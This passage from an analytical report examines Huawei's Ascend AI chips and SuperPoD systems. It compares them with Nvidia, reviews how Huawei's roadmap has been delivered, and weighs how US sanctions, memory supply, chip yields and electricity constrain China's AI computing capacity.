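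The design therefore suits some models, such as "mixture of experts" models, better than others. These models have many specialised parts but use only a few for each token. Developers can spread the parts over many chips, and the messages between chips are small. If the software keeps most traffic local, the extra chips and memory can partly make up for each chip's weakness.

### Xu's comparisons with Nvidia and xAI

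Xu's headline speeds are the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed. An Atlas 950 with 8,192 chips at 1 PFLOPS each has a peak speed of about 8 EFLOPS in FP8. The Atlas 950 SuperCluster would join 64 of these machines, for a total of 524,288 chips and 524 EFLOPS. Neither speed allows for the time that chips spend waiting.

He then compared the SuperPoD with Nvidia's NVL144, a system planned for late 2026, and the SuperCluster with Colossus, the computing cluster of Elon Musk's xAI. Dividing his ratios shows how much work each rival processor does.

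| Comparison | Huawei's advantage in processors | Huawei's advantage in computing power | Ascend 950DTs needed to match one rival processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD and Nvidia NVL144 | 56.8 times | 6.7 times | About 8.5 |
| Atlas 950 SuperCluster and xAI Colossus | 2.5 times | 1.3 times | About 1.9 |

Even the ratio of 8.5 understates Nvidia's lead, because it compares one Nvidia die with a whole Huawei package. The 144 in the Nvidia system's name counted dies, and Nvidia has since renamed it NVL72, after its 72 packaged GPUs. The 950DT also contains two compute dies, but Xu counted it as one processor. One packaged Nvidia GPU has about 17 times the computing performance of a 950DT, close to the gap of 17.5 times that Epoch AI expects by 2027.

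For Colossus, the result is almost exactly the FP8 speed of an H100, so Xu was apparently comparing Huawei's future chips with Nvidia's 2022 generation. He was also comparing a cluster that already existed with one that Huawei would not sell for another year.

### Deliveries up to December 2026

| Plan of September 2025 | Outcome or current plan |
|---|---|
| 950PR in Q1 2026 | In mass production that quarter |
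| 950DT in Q4 2026 | In use by mid-November 2026 |
| Atlas 950 with up to 8,192 chips in Q4 2026 | In commercial use, with 1,024 chips in the machines that Huawei has shown |
| 960 in Q4 2027 | 960DT due in Q1 2027, 960PR in Q3 2027 |
| Atlas 960 with up to 15,488 chips in Q4 2027 | Atlas 960E with up to 4,096 chips announced for 2027 |
| 970 in Q4 2028 | Still due in 2028, with a 980 to follow in 2029 |

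Epoch AI confirms the 950PR's date. The first cluster built on the 950DT began operating in mid-November, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). The cluster cost a billion yuan (about 150 million dollars) and serves foreign customers.

By contrast, the Atlas 950 that 陶 saw in July had 1,024 chips in 16 cabinets, and Huawei described it as expandable to 8,192. In September, TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) gave the size of Huawei Cloud's system as 1,024 chips, with 1 EFLOPS in FP8. The demonstration model for an October conference was the same size, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026). The clearest evidence that Huawei was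 not yet delivering 8,192-chip systems is in Xinhua's *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026), which reported that the new generation raises the maximum from 1,024 chips to 4,096.

So Huawei has probably shipped only one of the eight groups that make up the full design. It has until the end of December to deliver the rest on schedule. Xu's comparison with Nvidia reverses at the smaller size. His ratios imply about 1.2 EFLOPS for a single-cabinet NVL144, against 1 EFLOPS for a 16-cabinet Atlas 950.

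Huawei almost certainly can't build a full SuperCluster in 2026, because one needs 524,288 950DTs and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 320,000 this year.

Sales of the older 910C machine have grown quickly. Huawei had deployed more than 300 by September 2025, more than 750 by July 2026 and more than 1,000 by September 2026. If every machine had the full 384 chips, that would be at least 384,000 chips.

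Foreign customers have had to wait longer and can mostly expect to rent the chips rather than buy them. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that Huawei had postponed the chips' global rollout. But Huawei Cloud opened its Ascend 950 service to customers abroad on 30 November, as promised, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

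### The 960 and near-packaged optics

Wang's new dates put the 960DT three quarters ahead of Xu's plan and the 960PR one quarter ahead. According to *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (李, 2026), the 960DT has 288 GB of memory, 9.6 TB/s of bandwidth and the speeds Xu promised. The 960PR should reach 8 PFLOPS in FP4, twice the original target. Wang said only that the chips would be "ready" by these dates. SuperPoDs built with them go on sale later, the air-cooled version in the second quarter of 2027 and the liquid-cooled version in the third.

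The Atlas 960E is liquid-cooled, so it should be the one due in the third quarter. With 4,096 chips at 2 PFLOPS each, it reaches about 8 EFLOPS in FP8, as much as the full Atlas 950 would with twice as many chips. The Atlas 960 that Xu planned would have reached 30 EFLOPS, with about four times as many chips as the 960E that Huawei launched. Huawei has not announced that it is cancelling the larger machine, and Shilov still mentioned clusters of 15,488 chips after Wang's speech.

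Its main novelty is near-packaged optics. Xinhua explains that the machine turns electrical signals into light only a few centimetres from the processor, instead of sending them further along copper. This saves power and avoids copper's limits on distance and bandwidth. Huawei (2026) said that 5,500 of its Hi-ONE optical units replace 48,000 conventional modules and save over 550 kilowatts, or roughly 134 watts per chip. It also said the machine would run twice as long between faults and be available 99.8% of the time, which allows about 17 hours of downtime a year. Huawei has made the individual SuperPoD smaller but still aims for the largest systems, as customers could link SuperPoDs into clusters of up to a million chips.

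### Does the linking make the chips more productive?

The case for SuperPoDs depends on utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful calculation. Wang cited a simulation by one of Huawei's laboratories in which building a 100,000-chip cluster from SuperPoDs of about 4,000 chips, rather than from eight-chip servers, raised utilisation 2.75-fold. At the same conference Yang Chaobin, who heads Huawei's infrastructure business, said that utilisation in a cluster of this size rises from 20% to 35%, a 1.75-fold gain.

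Yang's figure is easier to believe. If communication takes 43% of training time, which fits Wang's statement that it takes "more than 40%", eliminating all of it would make training 1.75 times as fast. A 2.75-fold gain would require communication to take at least 64% of the time. It would also raise utilisation from Yang's 20% to 55%. Perhaps the two men used different baselines, or somebody confused an increase *of* 175% with an increase *to* 175%. Wang's figure comes from a simulation, and Yang's may too, since Huawei will not sell a 4,096-chip SuperPoD until 2027.

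### DeepSeek's use of Ascend and independent tests

DeepSeek has provided the best evidence that the 950DT works in a large commercial service. On 1 December 2026 it published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950 chips, and said the chips were already handling substantial live traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives DeepSeek's figures for a two-hour period. Prompts averaged about 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and the rest of each answer arrived at about 138 tokens per second.

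The short wait is less remarkable than it looks because 97.2% of the input came from a cache of text DeepSeek had already processed, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026). An average prompt contained only about 2,800 new tokens. The throughput of 929,600 input tokens per second per chip also includes cached tokens, and excluding them it was about 26,000. DeepSeek chose the period and measured its own service, but outsiders can now compare Ascend with Nvidia's Blackwell chips because DeepSeek's code supports both.

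The record in training is weaker. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascend chips, but could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Ascend chips were used in some of V4's training, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, but Huawei did not say in which stage. In leaked remarks to investors, Liang Wenfeng reportedly said DeepSeek's allocation was about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he considered equal to 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series.

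Few outsiders have tested the new chips. In October 2026, Shan and Patel ran small test programs on a 950PR, timing chains of memory reads in which each read depends on the one before. The delay was about 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 parallel tasks and 182 with 56, but jumped to 391 with 64. This fits a chip with 56 vector cores (the units for general calculations), where any further tasks wait for a second round. Timing differences between the cores also showed that the chip has two dies. These results confirm the chip's design but not its promised speed.

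Shan and Patel consider Huawei's software ecosystem mature, while Epoch AI considers CANN far less mature than CUDA. They may disagree partly because they have different users in mind. DeepSeek has engineers who can write their own low-level code for Ascend, and in September it released Ascend versions of several of its software libraries. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028, or even 2027. A company without such engineers will depend much more on what Huawei and the open-source community provide.

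## US sanctions and how much computing power Huawei can supply

Xu's answer to US sanctions is to link many weak chips into powerful systems. China has enough electricity for this, but Huawei cannot yet make enough chips, mainly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory. The most detailed outside estimate puts Huawei's 2026 output of AI computing power at less than 4% of Nvidia's.

### The sanctions since 2019

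| Date | US measure | Effect on Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Entity List | American suppliers need a licence to sell to Huawei |
| May 2020, in force that September | Licences for foreign factories that use American tools to make Huawei's chips | The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC stops supplying Huawei |
| October 2022, tightened later | Limits on sales to China of AI chips and advanced chipmaking tools | Huawei's Chinese manufacturers cannot buy the best equipment |
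| December 2024 | Limits on sales of HBM to China | Huawei loses legal access to the best memory |
| November 2026 | Licences for AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies | Huawei's customers lose an alternative to Ascend |

The Entity List limited the supply of Huawei's first Ascend chips almost immediately. In TMTPost's *Huawei’s Ultimate Weapon is not AI Chips, Says Huawei’s Rotating Chair* (2025), Xu recalled that Huawei had so few Ascend 910s that it did not dare sell them to internet companies and kept them for key national industries and public services.

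The 2020 rule did more lasting damage because it forced Huawei to rely on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, which cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. SMIC uses older machines and prints the same layer in several passes, which is slower and riskier. Its best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead until at least 2030.

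The latest US rule took effect on 19 November and stops Chinese companies from renting computing power from foreign clouds, which they had done heavily (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). In October, before the rule, ServerNews cited South China Morning Post figures that put this rented capacity at the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

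### Xu's argument for linking chips

At the Analyst Summit in April 2021, Xu mostly complained about the sanctions. He blamed them for that year's worldwide chip shortage, saying that companies afraid of losing their suppliers had begun to stockpile chips. Stockpiling made the shortage worse, but so did demand for electronics during the pandemic and carmakers' badly timed orders.

When Guo Ping presented Huawei's annual results in March 2022, he proposed using larger chips and chip stacking to improve performance, so that products made with older processes could stay competitive. A larger chip made with an older process, or several joined together, can hold as many transistors as a small advanced chip, but needs more silicon and power.

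Xu turned this into a full argument at Huawei Connect in 2024. Xu restated its five points a year later, and they amount to four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI can keep advancing only if its supply of computing power lasts.
2. Mainland China will lag in process nodes for a relatively long time.
3. A lasting supply must therefore come from the nodes that China can actually get.
4. AI has become the main source of demand for computing, and this is changing how computing systems are built.
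5. So Huawei should design a new architecture and link its chips into SuperPoDs and SuperClusters.

The third premise rules out foreign chips that a Chinese company can buy today but may lose tomorrow. The fourth matters most for the engineering. AI calculations divide well among many processors, so extra chips can make up for slow ones, which would not work in a phone. In Energy Monitor's English text, Xu also said the US restrictions were unlikely to end soon. In Geopolitechs' blunter translation from the Chinese, he blamed the sanctions for the lag itself.

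Linking chips is Huawei's best remaining option, but it will be good enough only if Huawei can make enough chips and its customers can power them.

In his 2025 interview with TMTPost and other media, Xu admitted that Huawei's chip designers had gone from a generation ahead of others to one or two behind. "You use five chips? I can use ten," he said. He called each chip's computing power only "slightly lower" than Nvidia's, which greatly understates the gap between the Ascend 950 and Nvidia's B300. His explanation of why Huawei had built its own links between chips was more convincing. Intel had once let Huawei use its interconnect protocols, but a later ban ended that, so Huawei had to design replacements. He also refused to make Ascend compatible with Nvidia's CUDA software, in case Huawei one day lost access to it.

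### The tau law

He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's semiconductor business, presented the "tau law", a theory behind the company's approach, at an engineering conference on 25 May 2026 and published a revised paper in July. ZeR0 (2026), in *华为何庭波，发表“韬定律”V2论文*, reproduced the paper in Chinese. He Tingbo argues that engineers should measure progress by time, written as the Greek letter τ (tau), instead of by transistor size. The aim is to shorten every delay, from the time a transistor takes to switch to the time a data centre takes to complete a job.

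For a large AI job, the idea comes down to a simple relation:

time = amount of calculation ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation)

A newer process node mainly raises peak speed. Huawei can also add chips, or raise utilisation with faster links and better software. This is a sensible way to organise research but, unlike a law, it does not predict how fast chips will improve.

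The new technique is LogicFolding, which splits a circuit between two layers of silicon and bonds one on top of the other. Some signals can then travel a short distance between the layers instead of a long way across the chip. Huawei first used it commercially in a phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro. Levi Li (2026) reported in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* that Huawei claims 55% more transistors per unit of area on the same process node. Power use fell by 66% in the AI processor and by 41% in the fastest general-purpose cores.

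These are Huawei's own measurements, and its density figure counts the transistors in both layers but only the area of one. The chip takes up less room, but each layer of silicon is no denser than before, so LogicFolding does not let SMIC get more transistors out of a wafer. The July paper tones down some of the first version's claims. The first version based one scaling factor on experience in mass production, but the July paper calls it an expectation for the next ten years.

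Stan (2026) reported in *Huawei's 'chip queen' unveils Tau Scaling Law* that Huawei aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031 without EUV machines. Epoch AI considers stacking chip layers a reasonable bet, because China is strong in chip packaging and can still import most of the bonding tools. But it expects a stacked chip to use more power, cost more and have more defects than a true 1.4-nanometre chip. Huawei will also need the tools that are under export control to improve yields and to stack three or more layers.

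Yield, the share of chips that work, is the main obstacle for Ascend. Defects fall more or less at random, so the yield drops exponentially with area:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Huawei plans to practise stacking dies in phone chips first, and does not plan to stack them in an Ascend AI chip until 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to stack its own, much denser dies. Phone chips are easier to stack because they run much cooler and their smaller dies are less likely to be faulty. Epoch AI assumes for illustration that 70% of 137 mm² phone dies work. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800 mm² AI dies would work. If Huawei bonded dies in pairs without first removing the faulty ones, about half of the phone pairs would work, but only about 1% of the AI pairs.

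This makes it odd that Huawei credits the tau law for the Ascend 960's early arrival, as 李 reported in September. The 960 has no folded logic and uses the same process node as the 950. If the law helped, it must have done so through packaging and links between chips, which Huawei was working on before the law had a name.

Most other opinions come from people with a stake in the matter. *Tau Scaling Law to rewrite rules for chip performance growth* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, cited experts who thought faster data transfer could offer an alternative path. Cao (2026), in *Can Huawei’s breakthrough help China’s chip design software firms catch US rivals?*, found that Chinese makers of design software were enthusiastic and analysts were more cautious.

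### How many chips Huawei can make

In September 2025, *Huawei doubles AI chip output* (Gao, 2025) cited unnamed people who said Huawei planned for about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend range. Each 910C uses two dies, so 1.6 million would be enough for about 800,000 of them. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* added that the die total included existing stock and relied on Huawei's internal yield estimates. The figures are company targets, and outsiders can't check the motives of the people who disclosed them.

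Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is much higher, at 1.5 million chips, up from 800,000 in 2025. Epoch adds up the memory Huawei can get from each source and divides by the amount each type of chip needs.

| Chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
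| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Most of these chips have two compute dies, so the total implies about 3 million dies, nearly twice the leaked plan. Smaller dies may explain part of the gap. Shrinking a die from 665 to 400 mm² raises the yield from about 18% to 35%, using the yield formula above and Epoch AI's illustrative defect rate. A wafer also holds about 1.7 times as many of the smaller dies, so it produces more than three times as many good ones. Huawei does not publish its actual yields. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips, which supports Epoch AI's total but not its breakdown.

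Epoch AI does not sell chips, but it takes important inputs from SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the industry, so the two sources are not independent. The smuggling figure is the weakest. Epoch AI derived it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and an assumed price per gigabyte, and calls it highly speculative.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic because it looks at processor dies, a different part of the chip. It estimates that SMIC can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month. If so, Huawei could have plenty of processors and still lack the memory to go with them. But Huawei's Yu Chengdong said China's advanced factories could not meet the demand for phone chips and AI chips at the same time, according to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026).

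The Atlas 950 SuperCluster is designed to use 524,288 950DTs, but this year's supply of those chips would fill only 61% of one. Huawei's total output for the year would fill almost three if any Ascend chip could be used. Epoch AI also assumes that each 950DT carries 96 GB of memory rather than the 144 GB in Xu's roadmap. At 144 GB, the same HBM would be enough for only about 213,000 chips, or 41% of a SuperCluster. DeepSeek alone could take much of that supply. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the company wants at least 160,000 950DTs, although The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* described the order's size as undisclosed.

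Huawei's past production depended heavily on foreign parts. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC processors and South Korean memory in the 910C. In 2024, Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo. Chinese firms also built up about 13 million stacks of HBM before the controls on memory began. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile in 2026.

CXMT will then matter more than any chip designer. In Epoch AI's model, CXMT raises its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would still be about 1% of Nvidia's that year. Smuggling in another ten times as much HBM would cost over $40 billion and raise the share to only 11%. In an optimistic scenario, Huawei produces the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia in 2028. Somala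 and Bye (2026) accounted for Huawei's faster roadmap in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* and still thought Huawei was unlikely to catch up.

Huxiu's *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货* (2026) reports that Xu told reporters in September that Huawei's future depends on how much it can supply, rather than how hard it sells. He expected the world's supply of AI chips to catch up with demand around 2029, and China's perhaps later. Price rises support his view. Huxiu cites a Reuters report that quoted prices for 950DT cards had risen by 20% to 50% in two months, mainly because of the cost of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

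### Whether China can power them

Linking weak chips wastes electricity. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working* lists the power draw of the 384-chip SuperPoD as 559 kilowatts, compared with 145 kilowatts for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. At its peak speed of 300 PFLOPS, Huawei's machine uses about 1.9 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, 2.3 times as much as Nvidia's. These figures use rated power and peak speed, so the gap in real work will differ.

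China can tolerate the wasted power better than most countries. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calculates that since 2011 China has added generating capacity equal to that of the whole US grid. SemiAnalysis argues that where power is plentiful, it makes sense to accept a less efficient machine and build a bigger one. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) also considers electricity a way for China to narrow the gap. At the 910C machine's power use per chip, a cluster of 524,288 chips would need about 760 megawatts, less than the roughly 1,000 megawatts of the data centre that DeepSeek reportedly plans in Inner Mongolia.

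### The Horinger data centre

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied Huawei's large data centre campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, for Epoch AI. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images to work out how much heat the units could remove, and from that how much power the computers could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Water vapour and the blur of moving fans suggested that three of them were running.

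The images cannot show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from Huawei's estimated sales at the time each building opened, allowing four months for installation. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, which together have the computing power of 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

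Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents for the site's computing power, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. It projects growth to only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, when a building for Ascend 950s should open. Horinger is probably not China's largest site, since two others may match or slightly exceed it, but it is a fair example of what Huawei can build. It holds less than a quarter of the chips in one SuperCluster.

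### Do the sanctions work?

The case that US sanctions constrain Huawei rests on the quantity of computing power it can supply. The sanctions limit the speed of each chip by restricting the process node, and the number of chips by restricting memory. Huawei's output relied on foreign parts that it can no longer buy legally, and Chinese companies rent more computing power abroad than Huawei makes in a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues for keeping the controls, estimating that selling China three million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. This is plausible, because an H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, and Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total output for 2026 at 880,000 H100-equivalents.

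The think tank overstates the gap when it claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's output in 2026 is about 25 times Huawei's, so a hundredfold increase would take Huawei far past Nvidia's current output. The claim is nearly right only if Huawei is limited to Chinese HBM, in which case the gap is nearly 200 times.

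The opposing argument is that the controls push Chinese customers towards Huawei. Before them, a Chinese company had little reason to struggle with Ascend's software when it could buy a better Nvidia chip. Now it has to, and every model it adapts makes the next one easier. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a Bernstein estimate that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market could fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years. Xu says Ascend has already overtaken Nvidia in China, by the sales Huawei can count, but he gave no figures. Nvidia warned investors in August 2026 that its exclusion was helping rivals win customers and developers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called a Chinese shift to Huawei's chips a "horrible outcome" for America. Nvidia has a reason to stress this danger because it wants to sell in China, but DeepSeek's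 investment in Ascend software suggests the danger is real.

Huawei still sells far less AI hardware than Nvidia. It expects 12 billion dollars in revenue from AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia's data centre business took in 89 billion in a single quarter. Huawei started the Ascend line before the sanctions, so the sanctions cannot have created it, although they did bring it customers.

Like the US controls, Beijing's own policy protects Huawei's market. The US has allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 to China since February 2026, but Nvidia did not sell all that it was permitted to. Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia's hardware mainly overseas. Lifting the US controls would therefore not automatically give Nvidia its customers back, but it might still give China much more computing power if Beijing decided that it needed the chips more than it needed to protect Huawei.

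For now the evidence favours the first case. The controls have kept China short of computing power, and Huawei cannot make up for the lost supply from Nvidia. The second case will be stronger if CXMT delivers its memory on schedule, because Huawei would then have chips to sell to developers who had already spent years learning to use them.
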